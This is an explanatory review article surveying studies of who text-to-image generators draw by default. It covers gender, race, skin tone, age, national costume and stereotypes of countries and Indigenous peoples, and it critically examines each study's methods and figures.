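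DeepFace labelled 38 of GPT's 1,600 people Black, 6 Asian and 6 Latino. It labelled 42 of Gemini's people Latino and 23 Middle Eastern, but none Black or Asian. DeepFace also has an Indian category, but it gave that label to no one in either product's pictures. A group that never appears in 1,600 pictures very probably makes up less than 0.2% of what the generator draws for these prompts.

The two products had opposite gender defaults. Overall, 70.6% of the people GPT drew were men and 93.7% of those Gemini drew were women, so the pooled figure of 61.5% women represents neither product. The table also gives the share of people in the two lightest of the six Fitzpatrick skin types.

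| Prompt | Men, GPT Image 1.5 | Men, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image | Two lightest skin types, GPT | Two lightest skin types, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a human being | 99.2% | 13.5% | 89.3% | 69.4% |
| a person | 63.7% | 1.0% | 94.3% | 28.4% |
| an individual | 92.0% | 10.2% | 90.1% | 51.3% |
| someone | 27.5% | 0.5% | 93.0% | 69.2% |

Both products drew mainly young adults, with an average apparent age of 31.7 for GPT and 26.5 for Gemini.

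Gauri Sood, a Harvard student, found the same gender split in a 2026 thesis. Given the prompt "a realistic image of a human", OpenAI's older GPT-Image-1 mostly drew a young white man and Nano Banana a young white woman, according to Harvard College's *Thesis Investigates AI-Image Bias*. When a prompt fixed one trait, such as gender, the other traits stayed at their defaults. Harvard College gives no percentages, so its report supports the direction of Balestri's result more than its size.

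### Separating skin from lighting

Generated portraits often have warm, cinematic lighting, which makes skin look darker in the raw pixels. An audit that ignored this could underestimate how light-skinned the people are. Balestri therefore processed each picture in five steps:

1. Even out strong differences in lightness between parts of the picture, then blend the result half and half with the original to avoid artificial-looking skin.
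2. Correct the colours by treating the brightest background pixels as white.
3. Mask out everything except facial skin.
4. Sort the skin pixels into four groups of similar colour and average the largest groups, so that glare and deep shadow count for little.
5. Match the average to the nearest reference colour on each skin tone scale.

The method is better than reading raw colours, but it can't fully separate skin colour from lighting. The first step changes lightness, which is a large part of what the scales measure. If the brightest thing behind a person is a cream wall, the second step will make the skin too blue.

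The skin measurements are a reason for some caution about the White label. The people Gemini drew for the prompt "a person" had an average Monk score of 5.1, in the middle of the ten-step scale, yet DeepFace labelled nearly all of them White. Human labellers often disagree about who looks White and who looks Latino, so some viewers might see more Latina women in these pictures than DeepFace did. The absence of Black and East Asian people is harder to explain by labelling.

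The people in those pictures also varied little. Of the 400, 99% were women, and the group's Monk scores had a standard deviation of only 0.6, compared with about 1.5 for the people GPT drew for the same prompt. Balestri describes Gemini's range of skin tones as wider than GPT's, which is true on the PERLA scale but not on the Monk scale for this prompt.

### Eight downloadable models

Wei and colleagues found more varied defaults in eight models that anyone can download, using the plain prompt "A photorealistic portrait of a person, front-facing". On average, 49.0% of the faces were White, compared with about 11% of the world's population by their estimate. Proteus V0.3, SANA 1.5 and Kolors drew White people more than 80% of the time. In six of the eight models, over 80% of the faces looked between 20 and 39 years old.

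| Model | Developed in | Under 40 | Female | Black | Black women and girls under 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX-Schnell | West | 78.5% | 36.0% | 8.8% | 1.9% |
| Proteus V0.3 | West | 91.6% | 3.0% | 0.9% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | West | 97.4% | 17.2% | 13.9% | 0.6% |
| SANA 1.5 | West | 100% | 95.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Hunyuan-DiT | China | 94.9% | 82.2% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Qwen-Image | China | 82.1% | 12.7% | 20.1% | 1.7% |
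| Kolors | China | 93.0% | 46.2% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Wan2.1 | China | 98.1% | 47.2% | 20.0% | 6.4% |

SANA had the narrowest default of the eight. More than 60% of its faces looked like White girls in their teens.

The last column shows an underrepresentation that separate figures for race and gender would not reveal. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium drew 139 Black people in 1,000 pictures, not far below the 169 that the world estimate implies, but only 6 of them were women or girls under 40. If race, gender and age had varied independently in its pictures, there would have been about 23. Wei and colleagues estimate that Black women and girls under 40 make up about 5.3% of the world's population, and only Wan2.1 exceeded that share.

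Adding an emotion to the prompt changed who appeared as well as their expression. For "a disgusted person", the average White share rose from 49.0% to 81.4% and the Asian share fell from 26.3% to 2.1%. For "an angry person", the share of people who looked 40 to 59 rose from 7.5% to 53.8%. Happiness changed the demographic mix least. Results from a plain prompt therefore can't predict whom a model will draw for a news illustration about fear or a poster about anger, even if neither prompt mentions race or age.

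### Does a model draw its home market?

Hunyuan-DiT, from the Chinese company Tencent, is the main exception to the White default. About 90% of its faces were Asian, close to the Han Chinese share of China's population (about 91%), which Wei and colleagues used as a regional reference. But the label "Asian" covers both East and Southeast Asians, so the similar figures don't show that Hunyuan reproduces China's ethnic variety.

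Kolors is also Chinese but drew mostly White people, so a Chinese home market doesn't by itself produce an Asian default. The language of the prompt doesn't explain the difference either. When Wei and colleagues wrote the prompts in Chinese, the White share rose in Hunyuan, Qwen-Image and Wan2.1. In Kolors, the female share fell from 46.2% in English to 0.3% in Chinese, although the Chinese prompt didn't specify gender.

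Hunyuan could have learned its default from a more Chinese collection of photographs, or its developers could have shaped it through later selection and tuning. Outsiders have not audited the Chinese models' training data closely enough to tell. The result shows that image generators don't have to default to White people, but also that replacing that default can create another narrow one, since Hunyuan drew one Black person in 1,000 pictures.

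Wei and colleagues go further and argue that the region of development matters much less than the individual model. They used a divergence score that is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. For race, the average Western and average Chinese distributions differed by only 0.023, while pairs of models from the same region differed by an average of 0.306 in one region and 0.464 in the other. Part of this contrast arises because averaging several models cancels out opposite skews. Comparing individual Western models with individual Chinese models would be fairer. There were also only four models from each region, so adding another like Hunyuan would change the Chinese average considerably.

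The measured skew also depends on the reference population. FLUX-Schnell and SANA look less skewed against the populations of the United States and Europe than against the world's. The world estimate itself hides diversity within countries because it assigns most of them to a single race. It counts everyone in Latin America as "Others", including White Brazilians. This makes the estimate a poor guide to small differences, but the misclassification can't explain the largest ones. Latin America and the Caribbean hold about 8% of the world's people, so even if all of them were White, the world's White share would rise only to about 19%, far below the 80% or more in images from three of the models.

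### An American look

A default can also appear in the clothes, buildings and food around a person. In *Exposing Blindspots*, Seo, Ismaila and colleagues (2025) tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX.1 schnell, HiDream-I1-Dev, Qwen-Image and NextStep-1-Large. Their prompts covered 36 subjects, including houses, snacks, farmers, and brides and grooms. Some prompts named China, India, Kenya, Korea, Nigeria or the United States, and others named no country.

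The researchers turned every picture into an embedding, grouped similar pictures into clusters, and compared how each country's pictures were spread over the clusters. A score of 1 would mean that two sets were spread identically. The pictures whose prompts named no country were closest to the American ones, with a score of 0.892. That is about as close as the Chinese and Korean pictures were to each other (0.888), and closer than the Kenyan and Nigerian pictures were (0.864).

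This is good evidence of a default look, but weaker evidence that the look is specifically American. The United States was the only Western country of the six, so German or Canadian pictures might have been just as close. The score also reflects the whole image, and most of the subjects weren't people. Seo and colleagues checked people separately, using ten pictures per occupation from each model for 12 occupations, and light skin dominated in most of them.

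In an earlier study, *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models*, Basu, Babu and Pruthi (2023) recruited 540 people in 27 countries. Participants rated how well DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion pictures of ten common things, such as a house, a road or a wedding, reflected their own surroundings, on a scale from 1 to 5.

When the prompt named no country, the average rating was 2.39. Americans gave an average of 3.35 and Indians about 3.2, while every other country averaged below 3. Greece and Japan were lowest, at just under 2. For DALL-E 2 alone, the Indian rating was higher than the American one (3.44 against 3.24), which American dominance alone doesn't explain. Seo and colleagues likewise found that pictures from prompts naming India were often similar to those from prompts naming no country.

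Basu and colleagues found that ratings rose with a country's population but had no link to its income per person. But their 27 countries were mostly European and included neither China nor Nigeria, so the sample provides little evidence about how rich and poor countries compare. The study also can't show whether the people in the pictures looked American, because participants rated things and places.

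### Have the defaults changed?

Stable Diffusion's tendency to draw White people by default seems to have grown slightly, according to the closest thing to a like-for-like comparison. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) gave four generations of the model the same prompts for 20 occupations and made 2,000 pictures with each generation.

| Model | White | Asian | Male |
|---|---|---|---|
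| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 56.7% | 18.0% | 77.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 57.1% | 16.1% | 77.3% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 60.7% | 13.3% | 81.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 62.0% | 15.2% | 70.1% |

The White share rose with each generation, while the male share peaked and then fell. A newer model can therefore be more balanced in gender but less balanced in race. These White shares are much lower than the 96% in Balestri's audit. Both studies used DeepFace, but their models and prompts differed, so the gap doesn't show that commercial products are more skewed.

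The rise of about five percentage points is small enough for technical choices to matter. Gupta and Brown made every picture at 512 by 512 pixels, although the two newer models work best at twice that width. They also set DeepFace to return a label even if it found no face. They checked its gender labels by hand on 50 pictures and didn't test the racial differences statistically.

No published series counts the race of the people that successive versions of a commercial product draw from the same bare prompt. Sood found that GPT-Image-1 tended to draw young white men, and Balestri found the same tendency in GPT Image 1.5. This suggests continuity, but their prompts differed. Gemini tended to draw young white women, whereas Ghosh and Caliskan, of the University of Washington, found in 2023 that Stable Diffusion tended to draw light-skinned Western men, but that comparison is between different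 companies as well as different years.

There is less evidence on still newer versions. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four models for a bride and groom at an outdoor ceremony, and all four drew a white couple. The models were Qwen-Image, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, and the successors of the products that Balestri tested, GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2.

Neither the wedding example nor the full benchmark can show how often image generators stereotype, because Dai and colleagues started with 4,705 scenes and kept only the 1,831 in which Qwen-Image leaned towards a stereotype. On those scenes, the four models' average scores ranged from 3.16 for Nano Banana 2 to 3.49 for GPT Image 2, on a scale from 0 to 5 where 5 is the most stereotyped. But Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of the requests, most of them about race, religion or profession, so its average leaves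 out many of the relevant cases.

The number of people in a picture also affects who is drawn. *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education* (2026) tested GPT Image 2 and Imagen 4 with prompts about software engineers. Both models usually drew groups with a mix of skin tones, and the groups were more demographically diverse than the pictures of one person. An auditor who looked only at pictures of teams could therefore wrongly conclude that a company had fixed its defaults.

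Yin and colleagues found that replacing an image model with a faster one can change the skin tones of the people it draws, as well as the colours of objects. In their small test with 32 occupation prompts, skin tones from a fast version called Turbo differed from the original's by a corrected distance of 0.111. For another fast version, Lightning, the difference was 0.016, too small to distinguish from chance. A company that switches to a faster model to save money may unintentionally change whom its product draws.

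In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) used common prompts on 27 generators, including Midjourney v6, v7 and v8, GPT Image 1.5 and GPT Image 2. Some of the prompts left out ethnicity. The study concerns attractiveness, but labelling the images from those prompts by race would allow a better comparison across versions and show directly whether the defaults had changed. Software alone may be unreliable for this labelling. In the same study, automated scores showed the gap in attractiveness between Midjourney's faces and photographs of real people shrinking from v6 to v8, while human raters saw it grow.

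## Whom do they draw when the prompt names a diverse place?

When a prompt names a diverse country, image generators usually draw one recognisable type of person, but that person doesn't always belong to the country's largest group. In 2024, most of the leading tools drew Australian mothers as white. A year earlier, Midjourney drew Indians as old men in turbans in nearly every image. For much of the Middle East, South Asia and Africa, clothes mainly define the type, and some images even show people jogging in traditional dress. Researchers have counted clothes more often than ethnic groups, so the evidence is stronger for clothing than for which ethnic group represents each country.

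### "A person from Oceania"

Ghosh and Caliskan (2023) ran an early test in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*. They used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to draw people from six continents and 27 countries. For each place, they asked for a person, a man, a woman and a person of nonbinary gender. They added four prompts that named no place and generated 50 pictures for each of the 136 prompts.

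Ghosh and Caliskan compared prompts by converting each picture to a CLIP embedding and averaging the cosine similarity over all 2,500 pairs with one picture from each prompt. Pictures of "a person from Oceania" scored 0.77 against pictures of Australians and 0.74 against New Zealanders, but only 0.31 against Papua New Guineans. When people rated the same kinds of pairs, those they called "very similar" mostly scored above 0.63, and those they called "somewhat dissimilar" mostly scored between 0.28 and 0.41. Pictures of "a person", with no place named, also scored 0.31 against Papua New Guineans, so adding "from Oceania" to the prompt seems to have brought the pictures no closer to them.

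These scores don't show how many people in the Oceania set looked Papua New Guinean. If a typical picture of a light-skinned Australian scores 0.31 against the Papua New Guinean set, an average of 0.31 would mean that nobody did. But if the Australian pictures score 0.20 and Papua New Guinean ones score 0.90, the same average would mean that about 8 of the 50 people did. Clothes also affect the scores. The Papua New Guineans in the study had feathered headdresses, so a Papua New Guinean in an office shirt might have scored low against them.

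Ghosh and Caliskan call the result an erasure of Indigenous peoples, who they say outnumber the descendants of colonisers in Oceania as a whole. Population figures don't support the claim about numbers. United Nations estimates for 2023 put about 45.6 million people in Oceania, including 26.4 million in Australia, 5.2 million in New Zealand and 10.3 million in Papua New Guinea, where most people are Indigenous. About 1 million Australians are Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander, and about 0.9 million New Zealanders are Māori. Even if everyone in the rest of Oceania were Indigenous, Indigenous people would total about 16 million, or 35% of the region's population.

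The pictures may still have under-represented Papua New Guineans, who make up about 23% of Oceania's people. A set of 50 pictures that matched the population would include about 11 of them. The similarity score is consistent with 8, which would be a small shortfall, but also with none at all.

Population size doesn't explain the results for other continents. Pictures of "a person from Asia" were most like those of Japanese people, with similarity scores of 0.70 to 0.79, and least like those of Bangladeshis, with 0.42 to 0.49. Japan has the smallest population of the six Asian countries in the study. Pictures of Africans were most like those of Ethiopians and least like those of Egyptians.

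Ghosh and Caliskan also noticed no Indigenous people among the Americans, but this is weak evidence of erasure. In the 2020 census, about 2.9% of Americans identified as American Indian or Alaska Native, alone or with another race. A generator that matched this share would still draw none in about 23% of 50-picture sets, and many of the Indigenous people it did draw would not look Indigenous to a viewer.

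The sets also differed in variance, which was between 0.10 and 0.12 for countries such as the United States, Britain and Australia, and below 0.01 for Papua New Guinea, Egypt, Bangladesh and Ethiopia. Ghosh and Caliskan take the low variance to mean that pictures of less privileged groups are more homogeneous. That is plausible, but they seem to have measured the variance of the similarity scores, which would also be low if the pictures in a set were all equally different from one another. The average similarity within each set would have been a better measure.

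### A hundred people from each country

In 2023, the news site Rest of World published counts from 100 Midjourney pictures for each nationality, using prompts such as "an Indian person" and "a Mexican person".

| Prompt | What the 100 pictures showed | Missing or rare |
|---|---|---|
| An Indian person | 99 apparent men, almost all over 60; 92 people in a turban or similar headwear | Women, young people, anyone visibly Muslim |
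| A Mexican person | 99 pictures with a sombrero or similar hat | People in everyday clothes; no count of ethnic groups |
| A Nigerian person | Very similar people, many in a generic traditional dress; no counts | Hijab-like headscarves, the full range of skin tones |
| An American person | 100 pictures with a US flag; 94 women, 5 men and 1 masked figure | Men; no count of racial groups |

Chance can't explain gaps this large. Muslims make up just over 14% of India's population, so the probability that a random sample of 100 Indians would include no Muslims is less than one in three million. But religion often isn't visible, and the journalists could only look for signs of it. Most of the people had prayer beads or similar jewellery and a mark on the forehead associated with Hinduism, while signs of Islam were noticeably absent.

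The evidence on Nigerian Muslims is weaker. About half of Nigerians are Muslim, and Rest of World saw very few headscarves resembling a hijab. But in almost every country, most of the pictures for "person" showed men, so hijabs may be rare partly because there were few women.

The Americans were the exception on gender, and Longreads describes them as mostly white, light-skinned women posing in front of the flag. Non-Hispanic white people make up a little under 60% of the US population, and the published evidence doesn't include a count of how many images showed white people, so it is unclear how far Midjourney over-represented them.

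Asking for a woman also changed the person's apparent age and skin tone. The men pictured for most countries looked over 60, while most women looked between 18 and 40. For China, India, Indonesia and Mexico, the median skin tone for "woman" was at least two steps lighter on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale than for "person". Women still wore their country's national costume. Indonesian women wore headscarves, or flowers in their hair with large earrings, and Chinese women wore hanfu, a traditional style of robe.

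Stable Diffusion drew women from Latin America as a sexualised type. Ghosh and Caliskan used a program to score how sexually suggestive each picture was. The average was 0.77 for women from Venezuela, 0.39 for women from India and 0.16 for women from Britain. Stable Diffusion's filter had already blacked out 17 of the 150 pictures of women from Colombia, Venezuela and Peru, so the true averages for those countries were probably higher.

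### When the majority stands for everyone

Australia is the clearest case of a majority group dominating the images. For *Generative Imaginaries of Australia*, Leaver and Srdarov (2025) gave 55 very short prompts about Australia to five commercial tools (Adobe Firefly, Dream Studio, DALL-E 3, Meta AI and Midjourney) in May 2024. They left the tools on their default settings and kept the first image or images returned, about 700 in all.

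In *‘Australiana’ images made by AI are racist and full of tired cliches*, Leaver and Srdarov report that every "Australian father" was white. The fathers were usually outdoors with their children, though some held wild animals instead, including an iguana, which isn't native to Australia. "An Australian mother" was typically a white, blonde woman in neutral colours with a baby in a pleasant house. None of the mothers was Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander unless the prompt asked for it.

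Leaver and Srdarov don't give the number of pictures per prompt, which matters when a group is small. Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people are about 3.8% of Australia's population, so a random set of 20 Australians would include none of them about 46% of the time. Chance is a less likely explanation for the absence of Asian fathers. About 17% of Australians reported Asian ancestry in the 2021 census, and a random set of 20 would leave them all out only about 2% of the time.

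Firefly did the opposite with mothers and drew only Asian women, a minority group, perhaps because of how Adobe adjusts prompts to make its pictures more diverse. Pooling the images from all five tools would have shown a mixture of white and Asian mothers, although each tool alone offered little or no variety.

The overrepresented group isn't always the local majority. Mucher and colleagues found that Imagen 4 Fast drew far too many white people for majority-Black Baltimore, so its pictures were closer to the national majority than to the city's. The default can even come from outside the country. Rest of World describes 195 national Barbie dolls that BuzzFeed made with Midjourney in 2023, in which the dolls for Singapore, Thailand and the Philippines all had blonde hair. Barbie is usually blonde, though, and that may have influenced the images more than anything Midjourney had learned about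 people in those countries.

Naming the missing group makes it appear, but often as a caricature. Leaver and Srdarov asked all five tools for "an Australian's house" and "an Aboriginal Australian's house". Meta AI drew a brick house with a lawn and a swimming pool for the first prompt, and a grass-roofed hut on red dirt with a fire pit in front for the second. The other tools produced similar contrasts. In August 2025, they tried the two prompts again in ChatGPT, which had just received OpenAI's GPT-5, and again got a suburban brick house and a hut in the outback. That was only one picture for each prompt, but it shows that the stereotype could persist after a change of model.

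McMullan and Stasiuk (2025), in *How AI images are ‘flattening’ Indigenous cultures*, cite a National Indigenous Times report that Adobe hosted AI-generated stock images of "Indigenous Australians" who did not resemble Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people. An audit that relied on the captions would count these pictures as representing Indigenous Australians.

### A minority as the national emblem

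Men over 60 make up about 5% of India's population, but almost everyone in Midjourney's pictures of Indian people was a man over 60. Sangeeta Kamat, a professor who has worked on diversity in Indian higher education, told Rest of World that many of them resembled a *sadhu*, a kind of Hindu holy man, and that the clothes were excessive even for a *sadhu*.

An audit based on race would miss this. A classifier with an "Indian" category could label all 100 people correctly, and the images would appear to match India's population perfectly. A comparison by religion might also look tolerable, because nearly 80% of Indians are Hindu. The distortion is in age, gender and way of life, so an auditor has to measure those too.

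One region can also stand for a whole country. *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), which used focus groups to study South Asian images, found that the default for India was North Indian. In its clearest example, "Indian food" produced only North Indian dishes in both Stable Diffusion and DALL-E. The evidence on people is weaker. One set of pictures in the paper shows children eating street food in the northern city of Varanasi, and several of them have light skin. This suggests a preference for light skin more than for northerners, because the prompt named a northern city.

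Image generators also use particular clothes to mark people from smaller Indian groups. Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators*, compared pairs of prompts that differed only in the group named. In the images, a Hindu surgeon wore a surgical cap, while a Muslim surgeon wore a religious skullcap. A Muslim bowler in the national cricket team also wore a skullcap, although many Muslim bowlers have played for India without one. People from three north-eastern states wore red or red-patterned clothes whether the prompt asked for a university speaker, a shopkeeper or a conference delegate.

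Caste changed the setting as well as the person. A professor from the Brahmin caste, at the top of the traditional hierarchy, sat in what looked like a classroom. A Dalit professor, from a group that the hierarchy excludes, taught students sitting on the ground outdoors. A Brahmin appeared inside a temple and a Dalit outside one, which mirrors a form of discrimination that Indian law forbids. Ghosh and colleagues made 25 Stable Diffusion pictures and one DALL-E 3 picture for each prompt but give examples rather than counts, so their results don't show how often these stereotypes occur.

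### Costume in place of variety

In other cases no single ethnic group stands for the country, because the clothes don't belong to any particular group. Nigeria has more than 300 ethnic groups, many with distinctive dress. The Tiv, for example, wear black and white stripes, and a red cap has a special meaning among the Igbo. Doyin Atewologun, who runs the leadership consultancy Delta, told Rest of World that Midjourney's Nigerians instead wore a generalised outfit of head ties, short caps, big jewellery, and reds, yellows and oranges. Similarly, a viewer can learn little from a sombrero about whether its wearer is Indigenous, of African descent or of mixed ancestry.

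*Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (Alsudais, 2025) has the broadest count of traditional clothing. The current version covers 206 nationalities (an earlier one covered 208) and compares DALL-E 3 with Gemini 3 Pro Preview, also known as Nano Banana Pro. For every nationality, each model made one picture of people doing each of five things: cooking at home, drinking coffee in a coffee shop, jogging, playing soccer in a park and working on a laptop. Alsudais labelled all 2,060 pictures by hand.

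Traditional dress appeared in 28.4% of the images, with 31.1% for DALL-E 3 and 25.7% for the newer Gemini model. The share varied widely by region and was highest for the Middle East and North Africa (70.4%), followed by South Asia (65.0%). When Gemini drew couples cooking, 19 of the 21 pictures for the Middle East and North Africa included traditional dress.

Poorer countries also had higher shares, with 53.3% for low-income countries, but the share was linked less strongly to income (0.28) than to region (0.43), on a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. This makes sense because the Middle East includes some of the world's richest countries and some very poor ones.

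A high share of traditional dress isn't necessarily an error. Many men in the Gulf states wear a long white robe every day, including to coffee shops, and Alsudais had no figures on what people in each country wear. The labels also applied to whole pictures, so one person in traditional dress was enough for a picture to count, even if that person was one of a group of six or a spectator at a soccer match. Alsudais suggests that this is why pictures of a single person working had the lowest share.

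The jogging and soccer pictures are better evidence because they allow a check that doesn't depend on local fashion. Alsudais marked clothes as impractical if they were unsuitable for the sport, such as robes or formal suits, and found them in 15.9% of the pictures. The rate was higher for Gemini (18.2%) than for DALL-E 3 (13.6%), although Gemini drew traditional dress less often overall.

DALL-E 3's prompt revision probably contributed to the traditional dress. It added "wearing traditional Saudi Arabian attire" to a prompt for a Saudi couple cooking at home. The word "traditional" appeared in 50.3% of the rewritten prompts for pictures with traditional dress and in 16.6% of those for other pictures. These figures imply that about 58% of pictures had traditional dress when the rewritten prompt contained the word, compared with about 21% when it did not. The word sometimes describes the food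 or the kitchen, so the figures don't isolate the effect of asking for traditional clothes. About half of the pictures with traditional dress came from prompts without the word, so the rewriting can't be the whole explanation.

An automated check might not flag the problem. Alsudais used three models, CLIP, ALIGN and GPT-4.1 mini, to score how well each picture matched its prompt. Pictures with traditional dress scored higher when the prompt named the country, but this advantage shrank or reversed when Alsudais removed the name. A developer who used such scores to pick the best picture could therefore end up choosing more pictures with traditional dress.

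Alsudais's pictures include people from Brazil, Malaysia, South Africa, New Zealand and Canada, all good places to test whether one ethnic group stands for a mixed population. But the labels cover only clothing, and ten pictures per country are too few to estimate ethnic shares. Ghosh and Caliskan made 200 pictures for each of Brazil, Canada, New Zealand and South Africa (50 for each of four prompts), but chose to describe faces as lighter or darker rather than assign them a race. For these countries there is evidence about clothing and skin tone, but no count of ethnic groups that would show whether, for example, Māori or Malaysian Indians are missing.

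### Does the costume change with the activity?

If images showed traditional dress only because people really wear it, the clothes should change when the prompt describes an activity that calls for something else. Ghosh and colleagues tested this in August 2025. They define exoticism as exaggerating particular features of a culture, often at the expense of accuracy, and argue that these features persist when the prompt changes.

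Researchers compared 13 countries in what they call the "Global South", from India and Egypt to Honduras and Papua New Guinea, with the United States, Britain and Australia. Stable Diffusion made 25 pictures for each combination of country and activity, with activities including cooking, hiking, working, shopping for groceries and playing tennis, golf or soccer. The researchers then measured how similar these were to pictures with no stated activity. For example, they compared pictures of Libyans shopping with pictures of Libyans. A high score means the activity made little difference to the picture.

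| Country or group | Average similarity to the same nationality with no stated activity |
|---|---|
| United States | 0.36 |
| Britain | 0.42 |
| Australia | 0.42 |
| Colombia (lowest of the 13) | 0.63 |
| India | 0.70 |
| Mexico | 0.74 |
| Sudan | 0.81 |
| Papua New Guinea (highest of the 13) | 0.88 |
| Average of the 13 countries | 0.74 |

The two groups of countries don't overlap. The pictures are consistent with the numbers. They show Americans and Britons wearing aprons to cook and polo shirts to play golf, while Mexicans wear sombreros to play soccer. Egyptians wear the striped headcloth of the pharaohs on aeroplanes, and Papua New Guineans are shirtless, with face paint, at work and in the supermarket.

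The choice of countries somewhat exaggerates the contrast. Ghosh and colleagues picked the three rich countries because earlier research had found that generators depict them well, and they drew many of the other 13 from studies of discrimination. The gap between 0.40 and 0.74 therefore doesn't apply to rich and poor countries in general. Japan, Poland or Brazil might fall in between. The measure also covers the entire image, so a generator that ignored the activity and always drew the same village would score high whatever people wore. But the sombreros and headcloths are visible in the published examples, and a pharaoh's headcloth probably doesn't reflect any daily habit.

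The images showed the same pattern for Indigenous people in rich countries. When Ghosh and colleagues added the word "Indigenous" to prompts about Americans and Australians, the people pictured wore traditional headgear and ornaments whatever they were doing. Even when the prompt asked for caps, Indigenous Americans wore feathers, while Americans wore baseball caps. Indigenous people at work handled sticks in the countryside instead of sitting at desks as Americans did. Indigenous Americans in parliament gathered around a fire, not in the official chamber shown for Americans. National averages don't reveal these differences, because the pictures of Americans and Australians generated without the word "Indigenous" appeared to include no Indigenous people.

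### How strong is the pull towards a stereotype?

In *ViSAGe*, Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2024) looked for many kinds of stereotype, not only costume, in pictures of 135 nationalities. They began with an existing list of stereotypes in words, such as "Mexicans, sombrero", and kept 385 attributes that all their annotators agreed a picture could show. They then made 15 pictures of each nationality with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and asked annotators to tick the attributes they saw. Half of the attributes listed were stereotypes of that nationality, and half were picked at random from the rest of the list.

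If annotators saw an attribute *n* times and ticked it *k* times, its likelihood is *k*/*n*. The stereotypical tendency of a nationality, θ, is the average likelihood of its stereotypes divided by the average likelihood of the random attributes:

θ = L(stereotypical) / L(random)

A value of 1 would mean the pictures were no more likely to show the stereotypes than anything else on the list. The overall value was about 3. For Nigerians it was 27, and for Togolese, Zimbabweans, Swedes and Danes it was infinite, because annotators never ticked a random attribute in their pictures.

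The overall figure is more useful than those for individual nationalities. With only 15 pictures, a few ticks for random attributes could reduce a very high ratio to an ordinary one, and about 30 nationalities had only one visual stereotype on the list. The list also mixes caricature with plain description. "Dark" counts as a stereotype of Sudanese people, many of whom do have dark skin, so an accurate set of portraits could have a high θ. "Poor", which annotators ticked about half the time for Bangladeshis, is a better example of distortion, because the prompt didn't mention money.

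Jha and colleagues' other experiment avoids part of this problem by testing whether the default pictures are closer to stereotyped or non-stereotyped ones. They made pictures of, for example, "a Bangladeshi person", "a poor Bangladeshi person" and "a rich Bangladeshi person", and compared the pictures' embeddings. For 121 of the 135 nationalities, the default pictures were closer to the stereotyped ones, compared with about 68 expected by chance.

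In the same experiment, rich Swiss people looked quite different from poor Swiss people, but rich Bangladeshis looked much like poor ones, a pattern that was common for countries in the Global South. A user who notices the stereotype and asks for something else may therefore get nearly the same picture. Stable Diffusion 1.4 dates from 2022, and newer models generally follow prompts better, so the result is a poor guide to how hard stereotypes are to override in current models. Gemini's joggers in robes suggest that newer models still tend toward stereotypes.

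### People of different groups in one picture

A diverse country also contains mixed classrooms, friendships and families, and a generator that can draw each group separately may still be unable to draw them together. AlgorithmWatch's *Some image generators produce more problematic stereotypes than others* describes a small study, published in The Lancet in August 2023, in which researchers asked Midjourney for a dark-skinned doctor treating a light-skinned child. Midjourney returned colonial clichés instead.

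Meta's image generator had a similar problem in April 2024. Mia Sato, a reporter at the technology site The Verge, asked it for an Asian man with a white friend or a white wife, and it repeatedly drew two Asian people.

These prompts specified who should be in the picture, so each wrong image is an error, as with Gemini's Nazi soldiers, but measuring how often the error happens takes many attempts. A related failure can occur when the prompt asks for only one person. Rest of World cites researchers who asked Stable Diffusion for "a poor white person" and still got many people who appeared to be Black.

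A generator that draws varied groups may still get a specified pair wrong. GPT Image 2 and Imagen 4 usually give groups of software engineers a mix of skin tones, but those prompts accept almost any mix. To draw a dark-skinned doctor and a light-skinned child, the model has to match each skin tone to the right role. Swapping the skin tones would leave the racial shares unchanged but produce the colonial cliché of a light-skinned doctor with a dark-skinned child.

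*When Cultures Meet* (Bhalerao, Ignat and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent test with "multicultural" in its title, covers individuals rather than scenes of a diverse population. Each of its 9,000 images shows one person from one country in front of a landmark, often in another country. The benchmark covers five countries (Germany, India, Spain, the United States and Vietnam), 25 landmarks, three age groups and two genders. A typical prompt describes a Vietnamese girl at the Golden Gate Bridge.

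Bhalerao and colleagues found no consistent advantage when the person and the landmark came from the same country, although they had expected one. They used CLIP to score how well each picture matched its caption, on a scale from −1 to 1. Indian and Vietnamese people at American landmarks scored 0.34, and Americans at American landmarks scored 0.33. The lowest score, 0.28, was for Vietnamese people at Spanish landmarks. These differences are small, and CLIP can give a good score to a picture that contains the right things in the wrong arrangement. The result suggests that a foreign setting is not a great obstacle in itself, but it doesn't show what happens when two groups are put side by side.

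The researchers also tried to improve the prompts by having language-model agents write them. Three agents, one for the person's country, one for age and gender and one for the landmark, questioned each other for two rounds, and a fourth condensed their answers into a caption. In a manual check of 75 pictures per setting, the image model Flux left out the landmark 15 times with simple prompts. With the longer prompts it made only 2 landmark errors, but 38 of the 75 pictures still had an inaccurate background.

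The longer prompts also improved the benchmark's fairness score, which measures how much the match between picture and caption changes when the caption swaps one nationality, age or gender for another. Lower is better, and Flux's score fell from 0.34 to 0.22. But a generator could get a perfect 0 by dressing every nationality in an equally recognisable costume. The benchmark encourages this because its simple prompts ask for a person "wearing traditional attire" and the agent for the person's country describes traditional clothes. A test for a country like Singapore would have to leave clothing unspecified, ask for a Malay and a Chinese Singaporean together, and count how often both appear in their assigned roles.

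## Who is harmed when one group stands for a whole country?

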